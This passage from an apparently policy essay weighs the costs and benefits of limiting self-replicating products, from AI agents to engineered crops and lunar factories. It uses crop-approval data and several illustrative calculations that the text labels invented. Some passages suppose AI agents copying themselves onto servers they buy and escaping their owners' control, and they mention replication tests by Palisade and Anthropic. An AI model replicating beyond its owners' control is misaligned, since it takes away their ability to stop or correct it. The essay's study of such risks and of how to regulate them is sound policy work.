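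On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't settle which incidents would count or what information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

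In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said one likely reason to use the channel would be an agent getting into computers in either country without permission. That could include a replicating agent. He added that both governments would first have to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell the other side. Sharing information may be the hardest part. China readily blocked Conficker's addresses, but China and the United States came into conflict over exchanging sinkhole data.

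On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue with China would continue in Shenzhen the following week, around a summit of Pacific countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. He said they had agreed to establish the channel, so it may not have been operating yet. Even a working channel would only pass on warnings. Each country would still need both the legal power to stop a copy on its own territory and a reason to use that power.

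### How much of the risk the lawful market covers

Supporters of limits can reasonably answer all these difficulties by pointing out that most commercial replication has to be paid for. At the invented rate of $10 per agent per day used earlier, running the bookkeeping start-up's 4,096 agents would cost about $41,000 a day in servers. Its hosts' invoices and customers' receipts would leave a record of the business. A firm that wants investors or insurance can't easily hide a population of that size, so a government could enforce permits and charges against it even if criminals ignored them.

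Firms that can be found may account for a much smaller share of the total risk than of the copies, but nobody has measured their share of the risk. Suppose that these firms own 95 of every 100 copies, and that each of those copies does $40 of expected harm. The other five run where nobody monitors them, and each does $2,000 of expected harm. The firms' copies then account for $3,800 of the $13,800 total, or 28 per cent.

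The share is larger if some of the unmonitored copies escaped from those same firms, because better containment would have prevented the escapes. If half of them did, rules on lawful firms could prevent up to 64 per cent of the harm. The actual reduction would be smaller, because some firms would break the rules and some containment would fail.

Lawful owners probably account for a high share of the risk from living products. StarLink, LL601 and the bentgrass all came from companies that regulators already knew. The record for software is worse, because Conficker, Mirai and Kimwolf had no lawful owner to regulate. But agents from a well-known company carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and a firm that sold self-replicating agents would create more opportunities for such accidents. Rules on lawful owners could therefore cover most of the risk from a product like the bookkeeping agent,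 but very little of the risk from a worm that a criminal builds with a downloaded model.

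## What would limits on replication cost?

Rules that bind lawful owners also restrict the useful things their products do. A firm that needs a few hundred copies might just have to file a form and pay a fee. The burden would be far greater if replication became a normal way of building factories, or if the law treated every automatic copy as a hazard.

### Factories that build factories

The most detailed plan for a useful physical replicator came from a NASA summer study in 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) proposed a factory on the Moon that could build more factories, so that nobody would have to send construction workers each time one wore out or used up the local minerals. The first load, or seed, would weigh 100 tons, which Freitas and Zachary (1981) compare with the payload of roughly four Apollo missions. Robots would melt lunar soil into a floor, then dig up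 more soil and carry it to machines that extracted metals, made parts and assembled them under a roof of solar cells.

The planners assumed that 100 tons of machinery could make another 100 tons in one working year. If each unit builds its own copy, after a year of setting up, the number of units after T working years is

N = 2^(T − 1)

That gives 512 units after ten years, with an output of 51,200 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary reach about a million tons by assuming that all the units can work together on the next one. N units then need only 1/N of a year to finish a copy, so the population grows about 2.7-fold each year instead of doubling. After 18 years, units working separately would produce 13 million tons a year, while perfectly cooperating units would produce about 4 billion, which they equate with humanity's industrial output. The promised benefit therefore depends heavily on an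 assumption nobody has tested. They also call their component figures "only crude estimates", and nobody has built the factory.

The factory could produce oxygen, rocket fuel, metals and solar cells without using the Earth's resources. A cap on copies would sacrifice some of this output, even though the factory would have no neighbours to harm. A ban on complete self-sufficiency might sacrifice much less. Freitas and Zachary cite estimates that a space factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needs and import the rest, such as microchips and ball bearings, which may be cheaper to bring from Earth. Importing these parts would also be safer, because it would make the factory a vitamin architecture, which its owner can stop.

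In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy on Earth could grow if robots built more robots. Binder, who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can already do all the mental work people do, at a competitive price. He applies a method of von Neumann's to US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. In his model, the economy as a whole copies itself, though no single machine does. Its physical output doubles about once a year, or every 20 months if people consume half of it.

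If output doubled every year, a rule that delayed the start by one year would halve output on every later date until growth slowed, though the economy would still reach each size a year later. Binder expects regulation to slow such growth but thinks stopping it would be very hard, because a permissive neighbour would collect the profits. Restraint would therefore be costly for a country acting alone. But Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, summarising his work, says output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. If so, careful rules might cost less than one would expect from the headline growth rate.

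Existing factories give some reason for caution about how fast production could grow. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that a surge in demand like those of past wars could double production of established types of robot every 10 to 16 months. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, and more than two years in most Western countries. Binder himself expects the economy's overall output to take several years to double at first, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. He also says that current AI is not close to meeting his assumption, so the lost growth is more relevant to estimates of future costs than to decisions about this year's products.

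### Everyday copying and the wording of a rule

Ordinary software already makes copies without human approval. An online shop may run two copies of its program on a quiet day and start 18 more when a sale begins. If each new copy needed the ten-minute approval assumed earlier, the last would start three hours later, when many customers would have left. Companies also make backups automatically, and AI agents start helper agents to divide up a task. A poorly worded law against dangerous replication could disrupt all of this.

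A rule could ban any automatic copy, copies made without human approval, or copies outside the owner's control. "Approval" could mean that a person approves each copy, or that a person once allowed the system to make copies, so the table lists these as separate rules. It shows how each rule applies to three harmless examples and two dangerous ones. In the first dangerous example, the bookkeeping start-up's agents buy servers for their own copies and the founders cannot stop them. In the second, criminals run a worm on strangers' computers and can still switch it off with a command.

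| Example | Any automatic copy | Nobody approved this copy | Nobody ever approved copying | Outside the owner's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop adds copies during a sale | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Allowed | Allowed |
| Nightly backup | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent starts four helpers, which stop after the task | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Allowed | Allowed |
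| Start-up's unstoppable agents | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Criminals' worm | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Wrongful hits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Different examples would change the totals, but the problem with "approval" would remain. A rule that requires approval for each copy would stop the online shop, while one that accepts approval in advance would let the founders, and even the criminals, approve every copy on the first day.

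The wording about control works best here. It doesn't cover the worm, because the worm's owners do control it, but they are already breaking the laws against hacking. The rule could also cover any copy that runs on a machine without the machine owner's permission, which would include the worm. A regulator could check control before anything went wrong by asking the firm to stop every copy in a test population within an hour.

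This wording would work badly for crops. Seed breeders don't control what grows from ordinary wheat seed after they sell it, so the rule would cover almost every seed sale. Legislators would need a separate test for living products, such as whether the plant can spread where nobody sows it.

### What approval costs for engineered crops

Crop developers have decades of experience with rules on replicators. The most quoted figures for the cost of bringing a new engineered trait to market come from two surveys for the trade association CropLife International. The consultancy Phillips McDougall did the first, which covered the six major developers, according to CropLife Australia (2011). ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011) names them as BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta. The consultancy AgbioInvestor did the second, with figures from BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta,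 according to AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022). The earlier regulatory figures below come from BIO (2023), an American trade association.

| | 2011 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of one trait | $136 million | $115 million |
| Regulatory part of the cost | $35.1 million (25.8%) | $43.2 million (37.6%) |
| Time from discovery to sale | 13.1 years | 16.5 years |
| Regulatory share of the time | 36.7% | 51.1% |

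The cost of the rest of the work fell from about $101 million to $72 million, while regulation became more expensive and took longer. The firms that supplied these numbers want lighter rules, and outsiders can't check each firm's accounts. The surveys also describe a worldwide launch, with permission to grow the crop in two countries and to import it into at least five.

Approval in a single country costs much less. Peter Phillips, a policy professor at the University of Saskatchewan, reports an average of $7.8 million for one trait in one market across about 50 studies, with a range from $53,000 to $14.8 million. If the $43.2 million in the industry survey covered exactly seven approvals, each would cost about $6 million, which is not far from Phillips's average. For a product sold worldwide, much of the cost may come from repeating the process in each country.

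Delay adds a cost that these totals don't include. In *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes*, Beghin, This and Jones (2024) compare two ways of regulating a gene-edited crop that contains no foreign DNA. Using the industry's 2022 figures, the paper finds that the crop must earn $11.26 million a year to break even if regulators treat it as conventionally bred, and $31.06 million, or 2.76 times as much, if they treat it as genetically engineered. The ratios in the paper's two other cases are 2.48 and 2.71. The US Department of Agriculture funded the work.

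The figure of 2.76 combines two effects. The stricter rules raise the cost of development by about 66 per cent, with future sums discounted at 4 per cent a year. They also delay sales by five years, which helps make each dollar of potential annual revenue worth about 40 per cent less at the start of the project. Dividing 1.66 by 0.60 gives roughly 2.76.

Some of this comes from the assumptions. Beghin and colleagues assume that buyers accept the crop more slowly under the stricter rules, and they count no sales after year 30, so a delayed crop loses five years of sales. Without those two assumptions, the ratio falls to about 2.0. They also halve the cost of breeding and field tests for the lightly regulated crop, partly because gene editing is more precise, a reason that has little to do with the law. Even so, many developers won't attempt a crop that has to earn twice as much.

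Small firms and public breeders suffer most from regulatory costs. In *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, a 2025 opinion article, Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth report that multinational companies developed 89 per cent of the 147 plants with new traits that Canada has approved. Small or medium-sized firms developed 15, and public breeders developed one. In Argentina, multinationals account for 90 per cent. Public institutions brought an engineered flax and a papaya to market before 2000, but Lubieniechi and colleagues say rising costs then forced such developers out. A publicly developed pig whose manure contained less phosphorus never reached the market, despite a long attempt to get it approved.

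Approvals alone don't prove that regulation caused all this. Patents, mergers and the cost of selling seed worldwide also favour large firms. Public developers have since produced engineered aubergines in Bangladesh and cowpeas in Nigeria and Ghana. But a fixed cost of tens of millions of dollars deters anyone developing a crop for a small market. In 2019, maize, soybeans, cotton and oilseed rape covered more than 98 per cent of the land planted with engineered crops.

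Lubieniechi and colleagues object most to rules that apply because of a breeder's technique, regardless of how dangerous the plant is. A law against all automatic copying would have the same fault. But they leave out the harm that regulation might prevent. Bayer's settlement with American rice growers, at up to $750 million, would have covered the regulatory costs of about 17 traits, although the rules in that case had failed to contain the rice.

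For software, the length of a review could matter more than its price. A crop trait may earn money for decades, but an AI agent can be out of date within a year. In a survey that Beghin and colleagues use, experts estimate that review of an engineered crop takes five years. A review that long would amount to a ban on most agents, even if it were free.

### Would limits also block research and defences?

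In their 2004 book, Freitas and Merkle argue that attempts to stop research on molecular manufacturing, including machines that might copy themselves, would make the world more dangerous. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, repeats the argument. It has two premises:

1. Attempts to block the research will fail, because no ban can stop every group for all time.
2. Such attempts will mainly slow the responsible groups that would otherwise develop defences.

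If both are true, a ban would leave people facing a dangerous replicator without the means to stop it. They would also lose the medical and economic benefits of the research.

The first premise is convincing if "fail" means that somebody somewhere will carry on, but less so if it means that a ban has no useful effect. A rule that halves the number of groups building a dangerous replicator might delay the first accident by years, giving defenders more time. Freitas and Merkle quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who argues that German missiles hit London, rather than British missiles hitting Germany, because a British act of 1875 banned private experiments with explosives and rockets. This is weak evidence, because the missiles came almost 70 years after the act, which left the British government free to build its own.

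The second premise is stronger, because criminals ignore laws that careful laboratories obey. Defenders also need to study working replicators to understand the threat better. A ban on every automatic copy would have stopped Palisade from measuring how well AI agents copy themselves between servers, and Anthropic from testing a worm on simulated household devices.

Neither experiment required releasing a replicator on the open internet, though. A limit on release or on numbers would have allowed both, just as the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA let research continue in suitable laboratories. The argument against blocking research is therefore not a reason to reject limits on where copies may run and how many there may be.

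Freitas and Merkle accept this distinction and propose a "carefully targeted moratorium or outright legal ban" on the most dangerous systems, with lighter regulation of safer ones. They compare this to the regulation of fireworks, where anyone may buy a highway flare but only military specialists may have high-yield plastic explosives. In 2000, Freitas had called for an international moratorium on experiments with physical machines that forage and replicate on their own, but exempted software simulations. He and Merkle add that molecular factories don't need to replicate to deliver most of their expected benefits, so the ban would sacrifice fewer of them.

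Limits on release could still slow defences in two ways. A firm that can't sell a replicator has less reason to pay for research on one, and some of that research would have improved containment. Some defences might also need to replicate, as Kurzweil argued. An example is a program that moves between infected machines and repairs them. The computer scientist Bill Joy thought a self-replicating shield against hostile nanomachines would be too dangerous to deploy. A government could permit such a defence in an emergency, but only if somebody had already tested it in a closed network.

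### Licences, head starts and large firms

A licence that costs every firm the same amount favours large firms. Suppose complying costs $200,000 a year and each bookkeeping agent earns $2 a day after expenses, as before. A start-up with 500 agents makes $365,000 a year and spends 55 per cent of it on compliance. A rival with 50,000 agents makes $36.5 million and spends about half of one per cent, so it might even lobby for the licence.

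Exempting small populations of replicators would be risky because they may not stay small. At one doubling a month, 50 exempt agents become 3,200 in six months. It would be safer to exempt firms that can show good containment, whatever their size, or to have a public body pay for the tests. Countries could also accept one another's tests, which would reduce the cost of repeated testing that crop developers complain about.

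Unlimited copying can favour large firms too, because an early lead compounds. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times the output of its follower. He worries mainly about states. A government with automated factories and weapons would no longer need its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, so they might lose political influence. A company with the same lead might buy its rivals.

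Which effect is larger depends on how long growth can continue. A limited number of small businesses want a bookkeeping agent, so the leader soon runs out of new customers and a latecomer can catch up. In that market, an expensive licence would probably protect the leader more than its head start would. In Binder's industrial economy, growth could continue through many doublings, and a limit that applied only to the largest populations might give others time to enter. Copying by customers would spread the product even more widely, but the owner's patents or contracts may forbid it, as Monsanto's did.

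### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose that a product would bring society $20 million a year, and a government requires a year of tests before its release. The delay costs $20 million. The tests lead to better containment, which lowers the chance of an escape from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. An escaped population does $100 million of damage a year. (All these figures are invented.)

Whether the tests are worth their cost depends on whether people can end the damage from an escape. If they can remove the copies after a year, an escape costs $100 million. If they never can, it costs $100 million every year. At the 4 per cent discount rate that Beghin and colleagues use, the present value of that damage is $100 million ÷ 0.04, or $2.5 billion.

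| | Damage ends after a year | Damage never ends |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an escape | $100 million | $2.5 billion |
| Expected loss that the tests prevent | $1 million | $25 million |
| Cost of the delay | $20 million | $20 million |
| Smallest cut in the chance of escape that justifies the delay | 20 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

The same tests waste money in the first case but are worth paying for in the second. StarLink maize, which disappeared, resembled the first case, while Scotts's bentgrass is closer to the second. A regulator who knew only the probability of escape would have treated the two crops alike.

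Delay can also do permanent harm. Patients may die while regulators review an engineered microbe that could have helped them. A start-up may run out of money before it gets its permit, or never catch up with a foreign rival. Including these losses could raise the estimated cost of the delay well above $20 million.

A government can reduce that cost by allowing a limited release during the tests. If contained copies could provide half the benefit, the year of testing would cost $10 million instead of $20 million, and a cut of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of a permanent loss would justify the wait. The limited release would have to be safe. A few hundred copies on servers that the owner can switch off are a reasonable test, but a few hundred plants beside an irrigation canal may spread beyond the owner's control, which the test was supposed to prevent.
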